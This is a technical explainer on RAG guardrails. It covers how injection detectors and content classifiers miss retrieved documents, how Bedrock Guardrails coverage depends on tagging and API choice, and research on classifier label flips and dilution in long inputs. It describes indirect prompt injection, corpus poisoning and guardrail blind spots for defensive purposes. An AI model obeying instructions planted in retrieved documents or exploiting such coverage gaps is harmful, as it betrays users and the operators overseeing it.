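# Retrieved documents and the safety classifiers that miss them

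## What does a safety classifier see in a system that retrieves documents?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model. Software fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from the question and the documents. Companies use RAG to build assistants that answer from their own manuals, policies and support records, because they can update the documents without retraining the model.

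Many operators add safety classifiers to such systems. A safety classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the one that answers, that labels text safe or unsafe. Surrounding software then blocks, alters or flags the text. Any check of this kind outside the answering model is called a guardrail. The common classifiers take the user's message, the model's answer, or both. RAG adds retrieved documents, which are often longer than both. Whether a classifier checks these documents depends on where the operator has placed it.

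### One question, followed through the system

Take an invented but ordinary case. An employee asks a company assistant: "How many days of unused leave can I carry into next year?"

Before the user types anything, the company has gathered a corpus, the collection of documents from which the system retrieves: personnel policies, wiki pages, perhaps contracts and emails from outside. Software cuts each document into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from source to response into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval, assembly of the prompt, generation, and delivery of the response. A guardrail at ingestion could scan every document once, as it enters.

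*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) gives notation for the stages after that. The employee's message is x. An input classifier, which labels text before the model answers, computes g_in(x), which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Her question passes. A retriever R_k then picks the k chunks that best match her question, written R_k(x) = [d_1, ..., d_k]. In the paper's main experiments, k was 5 and each chunk had at least 1,000 characters. With those settings, retrieval would add at least 5,000 characters to her question of fewer than 60.

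After retrieval, an operator can run a classifier on the chunks separately from the user's message, which is called document screening. But a check at this point may measure relevance rather than safety. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that converts the query and the chunks into vectors and measures how similar they are in meaning. If the average similarity is below 0.3, the software rejects the query. After generation, it compares the answer with the chunks in the same way, with a threshold of 0.5. Because both checks measure relevance, a dangerous chunk that is on topic could pass.

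Next, a template T joins the message and the chunks into the assembled prompt, x_RAG = T(x, R_k(x)). In a real product, the prompt also contains the company's standing instructions to the model, which can be counted as part of T. A classifier could read this whole prompt, computing g_in(x_RAG) instead of g_in(x). The model M then produces an answer y from x_RAG. Finally, an output classifier computes g_out(x, y) to judge the answer in light of the message. The operator could also give this classifier the documents, as g_out(x_RAG, y), or add a groundedness check, which tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer.

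Some assistants search by calling a tool in the middle of a task. The documents arrive as a tool response, after any check on the opening message has finished, so a guardrail has to run on tool responses to screen them.

In what She and colleagues call the normal RAG setting, the guardrails compute only g_in(x) and g_out(x, y). The employee's question and the answer about leave both get safe labels, but no classifier has read the five chunks that shaped the answer. This is a coverage gap, meaning that text reaches the model without a given guardrail reading it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails software, lists separate checks for input, retrieval, dialogue, tool calls and output, and describes the input and output checks as the most common. Its table of use cases places content safety at input and output only. The retrieval column has marks for personal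 data, knowledge bases and custom checks, so an operator could build a safety classifier there. The gap in this case comes from the usual setup, not from a limit of the software.

### Content classifiers and injection detectors

A classifier that screens retrieved documents catches only the kind of harm its developers trained it to find. Two families of classifiers are in wide use, and they detect different kinds of harm.

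A content classifier looks for harmful subject matter, such as help with violence or fraud. Its developers start from a list of harms. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of such systems, uses eleven categories, including cyber attacks, self-harm, hate speech and privacy, and applies them to both requests and responses. A current example of a classifier is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (June 2026), which has 4 billion parameters. It accepts a prompt, an optional image, an optional response and an optional policy written by the operator. It returns one label for the user's input, another for the response if there is one, and, on request, the categories of harm. It has no separate field for retrieved documents, so an operator who wants them checked has to put them in the prompt or response field. NVIDIA describes none of its benchmarks as a test on retrieved documents.

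An injection detector looks for text that tries to give the model instructions it should not follow. A common example in research is Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* defines a text as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, even if the text is harmless or the attempt would fail. Meta trained the classifier on ordinary web text, ordinary prompts and collections of known attacks. An earlier version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The detector reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so an operator must split longer documents and scan the pieces. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defences for agents, runs the detector on each new tool response separately and replaces any flagged response with a short notice.

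Developers mostly build content classifiers and injection detectors separately. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) builds a content classifier with seven categories and leaves injection to "a separate research line" with its own models. Nemotron, however, lets operators write a policy that describes injections, and NVIDIA reports a score of 0.90 on the prompt-injection part of one benchmark of custom policies. By default, though, each kind of classifier is likely to miss what the other is built to catch. A content classifier can miss a planted instruction in polite business language because its subject matter is harmless, while an encyclopaedia article on explosives can get past an injection detector because it doesn't try to override anything.

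### Two kinds of error

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that a classifier labels safe. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it labels unsafe. Real rates make the difference easier to see. On Meta's in-house test of Llama Guard 4, another content classifier, as NVIDIA reproduces the results in its model catalogue, the classifier flagged 69% of harmful English answers and 11% of harmless ones. Apply those rates to an invented batch of 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful:

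| | Label: unsafe | Label: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful answers | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 1,089 | 8,811 | 9,900 |

The classifier misses 31 of the 100 harmful answers, a false negative rate of 31%. It flags 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless answers, a false positive rate of 11%. Of the 1,158 answers it flags, only 69 are harmful, about 6%. That percentage would rise if harmful answers made up a larger share of the batch, though neither error rate would change.

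Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score counts as unsafe. A stricter threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that injection detectors reading the output of agents' tools raised false alarms on a fifth of benign outputs at their default thresholds. One detector gave its highest score to a routine message confirming a password change. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate, commonly at 1%, and compare how much each detector still catches. By that measure, Meta reports 97.5% on English text for Prompt Guard 2, which it developed. The figure comes from a private benchmark of direct jailbreaks (prompts meant to override a model's safety training), so it is weak evidence about instructions buried in a document.

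False positive rates also vary with the material being classified. NVIDIA ran Nemotron 3.5 on three collections of images and questions that it assumed to be entirely safe, and found rates of 0.1% on one, 3% on another and 6% on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents. A rate measured on chat messages may not hold for a collection of contracts.

Neither rate counts text that the classifier never read. If a harmful chunk reaches the model but the input classifier reads only the employee's question, the label "safe" is correct for the question, and the chunk appears in no row of the table. A classifier can therefore have excellent published rates and still be used in a system where it reads none of the retrieved text.

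### Three situations that call for different defences

Suppose first that a hostile outsider wrote one of the documents in the company's corpus. The employee still asks only about leave, and her message is harmless. Xu and colleagues write that the attacker "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt". Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields, a commercial injection detector, likewise distinguishes user prompt attacks, where the attacker is the user, from document attacks, where the attacker is a third party whose text arrives in a file, an email or a web page. A defence has to control what enters the corpus, inspect the documents, or limit what the model can do after reading them.

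Indirect prompt injection is one form of this. The attacker places instructions to the model in third-party content that the system later reads. This works because the model receives everything as a single stream of text and, as Microsoft explains, cannot reliably tell the user's commands from outside data. Meta's developer documentation for its detector, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, also attributes the weakness to joining untrusted text to the rest of the prompt, which is the step that T performs. The attacker may want the model to give a false answer, release private data or, where the assistant can use tools, take an action that nobody requested.

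Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents in a corpus to change what the model says or does. The attacker acts before retrieval, and the planted text can affect the answers many users get until somebody removes it. Some poisoned documents carry instructions, so the term overlaps with indirect prompt injection. Others only make a false claim in fluent prose that fits the rest of the corpus, or lead the model to refuse legitimate questions. If a document made a false claim about leave entitlement, for example, a content classifier would find no harmful subject and an injection detector would find no instruction. Research has concentrated on attacks. Among the studies that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 of 64 attack papers describe attacks that work mainly by poisoning, while 4 of 56 defence papers focus mainly on the integrity of the corpus.

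In another situation, the user wants something harmful and the corpus happens to contain it, though nobody has tampered with the documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tests this with Wikipedia, a source that most operators would consider benign. Five open models were asked harmful questions, once without documents and once with a set that included the article containing the answer. The models gave the correct harmful answer to between 6% and 26% of the questions without documents, and to between 41% and 91% with them. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the researchers supplied the article directly, so the figures don't account for cases where a retriever would have missed it.

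An encyclopaedia article contains no injected instructions for an injection detector to find. A content classifier that checks the user's message has a fair chance of catching a request that states a harmful aim, and a classifier that checks the answer provides another chance. Operators can also screen the corpus for dangerous subjects, but a chemical company or a hospital may need the pages this removes.

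Benign documents can also change the label a classifier gives or the model's readiness to answer, even when the user means no harm. She et al. hold that a general-purpose input classifier should give a request the same label with or without added benign documents, g_in(x) = g_in(x_RAG), because the documents do not alter how harmful the request is. In the five classifiers they tested, the label changed in about 11% of cases on average. Their main test set consisted of harmful questions, where a changed label can let a harmful request through, but they report that labels also changed on harmless questions, where the change can block an employee's legitimate request.

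The evidence on the answering models is mixed. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied articles that were on the topic of a harmful question but did not contain the answer, three of the five models gave unsafe responses at roughly the same rate as without documents, or a lower one. One model's rate rose slightly, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose clearly. Random articles on safe subjects produced the safest behaviour in every model, which counts against the idea that a longer prompt is enough to weaken a model's refusals. An earlier study by An and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect. By their count, 94.7% of the retrieved documents were safe, so the unsafe remainder was too small to explain the rise in unsafe answers. Document screening cannot fix this kind of failure, because even a perfect screen would let the safe documents through.

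## Why does a check on the user's message miss retrieved content?

An input classifier that computes g_in(x) receives only the user's message, so its label can change only when the message changes. Suppose the employee asks about unused leave on Monday, and all five retrieved chunks come from the company's genuine leave policy. On Tuesday somebody edits one of the policy pages, and on Wednesday she asks again in the same words. Let C and C′ be the corpus before and after the edit, and let R_k(x, C) and R_k(x, C′) be the chunks the retriever picks from each.

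| | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Message | x | x |
| Label from the input classifier | g_in(x) | g_in(x) |
| Retrieved chunks | R_k(x, C) | R_k(x, C′) |
| Assembled prompt | T(x, R_k(x, C)) | T(x, R_k(x, C′)) |
| Answer | y | possibly a different answer, y′ |

If a user sends the same message on two days and a retrieved document is edited in between, a classifier that checks only the user's message receives the same input both times. It therefore gives the same label, however good it is. We can conclude this without an experiment, but we need one to measure how often an edited chunk changes the answer, because that depends on the model, the retriever and the document.

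More training on user messages cannot fix this. Training makes g_in more accurate at classifying x, but x here is a harmless question, so even a perfect classifier would pass it whether or not the corpus is poisoned. Blocking the question would stop Wednesday's answer, but it would also have stopped Monday's. A developer could make the classifier stricter on topics where bad documents seem likely, but it would still have no access to the documents, and it would wrongly block some employees' ordinary questions on those topics. Only a check that receives the documents, or something they have influenced, such as the answer, can distinguish the two cases.

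### How far the argument reaches

A check on the user's message also misses documents planted by an outsider, because the attacker controls part of the corpus but not the message. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise some emails. One email contains hidden instructions that lead the assistant to delete everything in the inbox. A classifier that sees only the user's message would be correct to label it safe, since the user asked only for a summary.

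When a user wants something harmful from an untampered corpus, a check on the message can catch some requests, because the harm may be plain in the question. If the classifier flags the question, the operator can refuse it regardless of what the documents contain. But the classifier will still miss some harmful questions, and retrieval makes those more likely to get a harmful answer. Suppose it misses 20 out of 100, and the missed questions are typical. At the rates that Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured, those 20 would produce between 1 and 5 harmful answers without documents, depending on the model, and between 8 and 18 with them. Some questions also give no sign of their purpose. A short factual question about a toxic chemical could come from a safety officer or from somebody who means harm, and the dangerous detail is in the document.

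If a classifier reads only the user's message, x, benign documents cannot cause the label changes that She and colleagues measured. But the documents still reach the answering model and can change how readily it answers. When the question and documents are all harmless but the answer is harmful, a check on the question cannot detect the harm.

### Why builders leave the documents out

Many operators deliberately exclude documents from the check, and AWS explains much of the reasoning in its documentation for Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models. The service's filters, called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, cover both harmful subject matter and attempts to override instructions. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how an operator can limit the filters to part of the prompt, and lists lower cost and better performance as benefits.

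The cost of filtering retrieved documents is easy to estimate. AWS's managed knowledge bases return up to five chunks per query by default, according to *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*. AWS charges for guardrails by the text unit, a measure of length, and the European edition of *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about €0.26 per 1,000 units for the basic content filters. If the documents for each question came to ten units, that filter would add about €2,600 per million questions. A company could afford that for its own assistant, but a free public service with a hundred times the traffic might not be able to. Each additional filter has its own price.

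Latency is harder to avoid. A check on the question can run while the retriever is searching, but a check on the chunks cannot start until the search has finished. An assistant that searches several times during one task would wait for a check after each search.

False alarms probably matter more than either. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advises developers to keep their own standing instructions away from the filter, because "You are a banking assistant" looks much like an attacker's attempt to give the model a new role. Business documents such as manuals and policies have the same problem because they consist largely of orders. The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of chunks checked. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among k chunks is 1 − (1 − p)^k.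 With five chunks, a 1% error rate becomes about 5% per question. A 20% rate, roughly what *Passing the Test You Trained On* reported for the output of agents' tools, becomes 67%. The true figures should be somewhat lower, because chunks on the same subject will tend to trigger the detector together.

If an operator instead gives a content classifier the message and documents together, it may classify the message less accurately. She et al. found that adding even one benign, irrelevant document significantly reduced the quality of the classifiers they tested.

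### Testing the belief that the corpus is trusted

Operators leave retrieved documents out of safety checks partly because of cost, delay and false alarms, which they can measure. The other common reason is trust in whoever wrote the documents. AWS gives this reason when it describes a RAG prompt whose search results come from trusted sources and concludes that the operator may need to evaluate only the user's query. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* likewise notes that a RAG application might evaluate only user prompts and leave out search results. In its guidance on validating input to AI agents, AWS also calls user inputs the "primary attack vector".

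The belief is reasonable for some collections. If a personnel department writes every page, a second person approves each change, and nobody else can edit the files, an outsider has little chance of adding text. The test is whether somebody outside the organisation could cause text to enter the corpus without an employee reading it first. Many ordinary sources fail:

- **Email.** Anyone who knows an address can send text to it.
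- **Web pages.** The site's owner can change a page after the operator has approved the site, and visitors can often add comments or reviews.
- **Uploads.** The person who uploads a file may not have written it. A recruiter who adds a CV to the system is passing on an applicant's text.
- **Support tickets.** Customers write them, and employees usually read them only after the system has stored them.
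- **Shared drives.** Only employees may have access, but they save files from suppliers and clients there, and an attacker who takes over one account can write to whatever that account can edit.

An AWS blog post on filtering documents at ingestion lists downloaded files, web scrapings and user-contributed data as typical sources for RAG systems. AWS's guide to securing agents adds that an attacker may compromise a trusted internal source. The vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, includes a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025) that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information through AI command injection. This is evidence that outsiders' content reaches assistants in everyday use.

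A trusted corpus can also take in untrusted documents later. A developer may filter only the user's question because the corpus holds only personnel policies, and a year later a colleague may connect the support inbox. The guardrail's settings will be the same, but they will no longer be justified. Nor does a trustworthy author make a dangerous subject safe, as the tests with Wikipedia articles showed.

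AWS gives the opposite advice in its security guidance for agents. *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* lists validating only direct user input as a mistake and calls external content retrieval "the most commonly missed surface", though AWS publishes no count to support that judgement. AWS recommends running prompt-attack detection on all retrieved content before it reaches the agent, and restricting the agent to approved sources where feasible. The two sets of advice are compatible if "trusted" means a corpus that passes the test above, but the page on tags doesn't include that definition. A developer who reads only that page could easily assume that internal search results qualify.

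### What Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reads

Whether Bedrock's filters check a retrieved document depends on which programming interface the developer calls and where in the request the document sits. The older interface, InvokeModel, accepts the prompt as one piece of text. If the developer puts tags around parts of the prompt, the guardrail evaluates only those parts. Without tags, it evaluates the whole prompt, but the prompt-attack filter, which is Bedrock's injection detector, filters nothing.

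| What the developer tags | Content filters read | Prompt-attack filter reads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole prompt | Nothing |
| The question | The question | The question |
| The question and the documents | Both | Both |

As the table shows, a developer can lose one protection by adding another. With no tags, the content filters check the documents and the injection detector checks nothing. If the developer follows AWS's example and tags the user's question to switch the detector on, the detector checks the question, but the content filters stop checking the documents. The application will look the same in ordinary use.

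To include the documents in the check, the developer has to tag them as well. In its guide to securing agents, AWS calls tagging "essential" for prompts that incorporate retrieved content. It also advises using a new random tag name for each request, so that text inside the prompt cannot imitate the tag.

Converse, an interface built for conversations, works differently. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guardrail reads all the text in the messages by default, and this applies to the prompt-attack filter too. But once the developer marks any block of a message with a field called guardContent, the guardrail skips every unmarked block. The same retrieved chunk can therefore meet with three different treatments:

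- In the text of a message, the guardrail reads the chunk if the developer has marked nothing, or has marked the chunk itself.
- In the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the guardrail reads the chunk only if the developer has marked it.
- In a tool result, where an assistant that searches by calling a tool would put it, the guardrail does not read the chunk at all.

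AWS contradicts itself on some details. It states that the guardrail skips unmarked blocks entirely, then gives an example in which a word filter still checks one. Its summary table also lists system prompts as evaluated, without mentioning that the developer must mark them. An operator should test these cases before relying on either version. The interface's diagnostic trace helps by showing how many of the total characters the guardrail covered. In AWS's sample, the guardrail covered 39 of 72 characters because it checked the request for a playlist but skipped the accompanying instruction.

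Developers who let AWS handle the retrieval have less control. A notice in AWS's *Query a knowledge base and retrieve data* warns that guardrails cover only the input and the generated response and "are not applied to the references retrieved". AWS's *Introducing guardrails in Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock* (2024), published when the feature launched, suggested otherwise, because it places the filtering after the software has added the chunks to the query. Designing around the current notice is safer. For Bedrock Agents, AWS states that an attached guardrail covers the user's input and the final answer, but not what goes into or comes out of tools.

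In all these cases, the operator can check the retrieved content with a separate call. ApplyGuardrail runs the filters on any text without calling a model, so the operator can retrieve the chunks, submit them to ApplyGuardrail, and build the prompt from those that pass. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a newer interface that can check text at any point, including after a tool returns a result. This interface returns a score between 0 and 1 but blocks nothing, so the operator's own code has to act on the score. Since June 2026, operators can also run guardrails at a gateway between an agent and its tools, where the filters can evaluate the output of every authorised action (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

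Even a separate call can apply the wrong filter. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* includes sample code that sends each tool result to ApplyGuardrail and replaces flagged text with a notice. The code submits the results as "output", which applies the guardrail's output policies, but AWS's sample configuration for the prompt-attack filter sets options only for input. An operator who copies both should check whether injection detection runs on tool results.

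Other products, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Prompt Shields, leave similar choices to the operator. Defaults can also differ between versions of the same product. Agentgateway, for example, is software that can pass requests to Bedrock Guardrails before they reach a model. In one version of its documentation, a request check reads the system prompt and ordinary message text by default. In another, it also reads the results of tool calls. An operator who relies on the default could therefore gain or lose coverage of retrieved documents by switching between those versions.

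## Does it help to show the classifier the retrieved documents as well?

An input classifier can't catch a bad document it never receives, so one possible remedy is to pass it the whole assembled prompt, x_RAG. In the main public experiment on this, adding the documents made classifiers worse, on average, at recognising harmful questions and somewhat less likely to block harmless ones. The experiment used only documents assumed to be benign, so it could not show whether the classifiers would catch a bad one.

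### The experiment

*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, first posted in October 2025 and later retitled with "Brittle" in place of "Unsafe", tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful questions from seven public benchmarks. Each classifier labelled every question twice, first alone and then with the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia, which the researchers had cut into about 27.9 million chunks. Three of the classifiers were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, Meta's content classifiers. The other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose open models from OpenAI that the researchers turned into classifiers with Llama Guard's prompt. All five ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation between runs, so a changed label can be attributed to the documents.

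Eight open models wrote the answers used to test the output classifiers, with the retrieved documents in their prompts. They produced 54,179 answers out of a possible 54,360, because some prompts were too long for some models. Each classifier then judged each answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its documents.

A flip is any case where the two labels differ, and the flip rate (FR) is the share of cases that flip:

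FR = (number of cases with g_in(x) ≠ g_in(x_RAG)) / (number of cases)

For output classifiers, the flip rate compares g_out(x, y) with g_out(x_RAG, y). Nobody has to decide which label is right, so the rate is easy to compute on thousands of cases. But it doesn't measure accuracy, and a classifier that labelled everything safe would have a perfect flip rate of zero. The latest version of the paper therefore also counts negative flips, in which a correct label becomes wrong. On harmful questions, an input classifier makes a negative flip whenever it changes its label from unsafe to safe, while a change from safe to unsafe corrects an error.

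Input classifiers flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those flips were negative. GPT-oss-120B flipped least often, at about 3%, and Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, flipped most often, at 24%. Output classifiers flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15%, and about 64% of the flips in a labelled sample were negative.

The classifiers ranked differently for steadiness on questions than on answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest on questions and the least steady on answers. Of the three Llama Guards, Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict least often on answers. An operator who has tested a classifier on questions therefore still has to test it on answers.

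### How certain is the 64%?

Every question behind the input figure was harmful, so nobody had to judge which label was right. The answers did need judging, because a model may refuse a harmful question or answer it harmlessly. The researchers sampled 30 flips per classifier on answers to harmful questions, 150 in all, and judged by hand which label was right. They did the same for 10 flips per classifier on answers to safe questions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

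| Output classifier | Negative flips, harmful questions | Negative flips, safe questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22 of 30 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 23 of 30 | 3 of 10 |
| All five | 96 of 150 | 31 of 50 |

Of the 150 flips, 96 (64%) were negative, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 71%. Negative flips were therefore probably in the majority. Each classifier contributed 30 flips however often it flipped in total, so the 64% is an average over classifiers, not the share among all flips.

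The interval is much wider for a single classifier. Llama Guard 3's is roughly 19% to 51%, and its point estimate of 33% means that the documents corrected twice as many labels as they made wrong, so seeing them may have improved its judgement of answers. Llama Guard 4's interval is about 63% to 90%, so the documents almost certainly made its judgement worse.

### What the flips cost in missed questions

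On harmful questions, the flip rate and the negative share together give the rise in the false negative rate. Let f be the flip rate and n the share of flips that are negative. The classifier newly misses a fraction f × n of the questions and newly catches a fraction f × (1 − n). The difference is:

rise in false negative rate = f × n − f × (1 − n) = f × (2n − 1)

Llama Guard 4's label changed on about 1,630 of 6,795 harmful questions (f ≈ 24%). About 1,470 of those changes (n ≈ 90%) went from unsafe to safe and about 160 went the other way, a net increase of roughly 1,300 misses. The formula gives the same result, 0.24 × (2 × 0.90 − 1) = 0.192, or about 19 percentage points.

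The formula gives 0.109 × (2 × 0.72 − 1), or 4.8 points, when applied to the averages for all five classifiers. The paper reports an average rise of 7.3 points. Both figures can be right because multiplying two averages is not the same as averaging the products.

Averaging flip rates and negative shares separately can understate the average rise in the false negative rate when classifiers that flip more often also have a larger share of negative flips. For example, one hypothetical classifier flips on 2% of questions, and half of those flips are negative, so its false negative rate doesn't change. Another flips on 20%, and 90% of those flips are negative, so its rate rises by 16 points. The average rise is 8 points. But the average flip rate is 11% and the average negative share is 70%, and multiplying 11% by the difference between the negative and positive shares (70% − 30%) gives only 4.4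 points.

The same happened in the real data. Llama Guard 4 flipped most often, and nearly always in the wrong direction, so it accounts for about 3.8 of the 7.3 points. Working backwards from 7.3 and 10.9 suggests that about 83% of all the input flips, pooled, were negative. Operators should do the calculation for their own classifier, since the average describes none of the five well.

### More chunks, other documents and safe questions

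The researchers then varied one part of the set-up at a time. When they tested 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 retrieved chunks, flip rates rose only slightly with the number of chunks. Among the five input classifiers, Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to this change, and three hardly changed. Among the output classifiers, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one chunk to 15.5% with eight, while the others' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Most of the flips already occurred with one chunk, so retrieving fewer chunks would not avoid the problem.

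Replacing the retrieved chunks with random ones lowered the flip rate of Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models as input classifiers, but raised it for Llama Guard 4 and, slightly, for Llama Guard 2. For output classifiers, it lowered the rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points in every case except GPT-oss-120B. The researchers suggest that a document on the same subject distracts a classifier from the text being classified more than a random one does.

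The main experiment used BM25, a retriever that matches words. With Contriever, which compares passages by meaning, all five input classifiers and four of the five output classifiers flipped less often, but many flips remained. Flip rates also depended on which model wrote the answers. Answers from Gemma-7B produced the lowest flip rates in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the highest in GPT-oss-20B, and the researchers did not determine why.

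The researchers tested safe questions using 1,569 items from two benchmarks of harmless questions that classifiers and models tend to refuse. Input classifiers flipped on about 14% of them, but only a third of those flips were negative. Taken at face value, the averages mean the documents led a classifier to unblock about nine of every 100 safe questions and block about five that it had previously passed. The researchers count those five as a loss because the classifier had already judged them correctly. The benchmark questions have borderline wording, so a question like the employee's about unused leave would probably flip far less often.

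Llama Guard 4 again differed from the other classifiers, flipping most on harmful questions and least on safe ones. The GPT-oss models made the fewest mistakes on harmful questions but had the highest false positive rates on safe ones.

### Why benign text might push labels towards "safe"

Adding documents made input classifiers more likely to label questions "safe", so they missed more harmful questions and blocked fewer harmless ones. She et al. call this a benign-context bias. They suggest that classifiers may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or that more complicated inputs may leave them uncertain, with "safe" as the default. Their experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

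The hand-labelled flips suggest that the bias is weaker in output classifiers, if it exists there at all. Of the 200 flips, 107 went from unsafe to safe and 93 from safe to unsafe, which is consistent with no bias in either direction.

Some of the "benign" chunks retrieved for harmful questions may have been harmful, because they came from Wikipedia, and the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser showed that some Wikipedia articles contain the answers to harmful questions. That cannot explain the main result, though, because a harmful chunk ought to push a label towards "unsafe", and most labels moved towards "safe".

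In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) offer a third explanation, which they call dilution. They placed short harmful and harmless texts from 17 benchmarks inside longer Wikipedia text, after removing every Wikipedia passage that any of their screening classifiers flagged. They then tested 13 models on the combined texts, running two of the models at two levels of strictness, which gave 15 sets of results. The table shows the share of harmful texts that the models flagged as the total length grew. The last row averages all 15 sets.

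| Words in total | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Average | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 23.0% |

On average, detection of harmful text fell by 50 points. Across the 15 sets of results, the share of harmless texts that the classifiers passed rose by an average of 1.3 points. It fell in four models and rose in all the others. Those four sometimes failed to return a valid label at the greatest length, and the researchers counted each failure as a false alarm. Llama Guard 4 passed 92.6% of harmless texts at 256 words and 98.6% at 32,768. She et al. saw the same pattern in their input classifiers.

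The researchers filled the extra space with copies of the harmful text instead of Wikipedia passages to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection across the 13 models, at their stricter settings, fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia filler. Length alone therefore explains a smaller part of the loss. In six of the models, the researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the classifier's decision. The share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. When the researchers hid the filler, detection in long inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

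These results count against the idea that classifiers label an input "safe" merely because it is long. Wikipedia filler dilutes a harmful request, but its encyclopaedic prose might also make the request seem safer. Dilution looks like the better explanation, because filler made of computer code also cut detection, by 35 points across the six models, and it is hard to see why code would make a harmful request seem safer.

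### How far independent evidence supports the result

She and colleagues tested five classifiers with one corpus and two retrievers. They drew their questions from seven benchmarks, but about three-quarters came from just two of them. As of October 2026, no other team appears to have repeated the experiment with its own retriever and questions, but Chen and colleagues' work is an independent check on some of it.

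The later study covers more classifiers, and those that also appear in the earlier study, or are closely related to ones that do, behave consistently. Llama Guard 4 lost more than half its detections between 256 and 1,024 words, about the length that five chunks would add. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which OpenAI built on GPT-oss-20B, lost only about two points over the same range. The drop also appeared with filler from conversations and from Chinese Wikipedia, so it is not limited to English encyclopaedia articles. Neither study used business documents such as contracts or manuals.

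Chen and colleagues found a steady decline in performance as the amount of text grew, while She and colleagues found that additional chunks did little further damage. The results may differ because She and colleagues stopped at ten chunks, or because the teams positioned the harmful text differently. She and colleagues always put the question at the end of the prompt, after the documents. Chen and colleagues placed the harmful text at five different points, and in prompts of 16,384 words the classifiers caught it 31 points more often at the two ends than in the middle. An operator whose template puts the question between two blocks of documents may therefore see larger losses than She and colleagues did.

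The two studies also disagree about whether relevant filler does less harm to detection. In Chen and colleagues' tests, filler on the same subject as the harmful text reduced detection by about 2 to 4 points less than random filler did, depending on length. They think a related subject keeps the idea of risk active. The study by She and colleagues found the opposite for most output classifiers, although its Llama Guard 4 results on input agree with Chen's. The effect is small in both studies, and they are hard to compare directly because She's counted any change of label, while Chen's counted missed harmful texts.

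kNNGuard, a different kind of guardrail that needs no training, also weakens on long inputs. It compares a language model's internal state on a new input with its state on 100 labelled examples. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested it on harmful content with a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for the part that uses internal states fell from 0.742 on short inputs to 0.554 on those above 1,000 tokens. Dilution was probably not the main cause, because the long prompts contained signs of harm throughout. Using longer labelled examples for long inputs raised the score to 0.722. Some of the weakness in other guardrails may also come from training them mostly on short messages, in which case longer training examples would help.

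### Two attempted repairs

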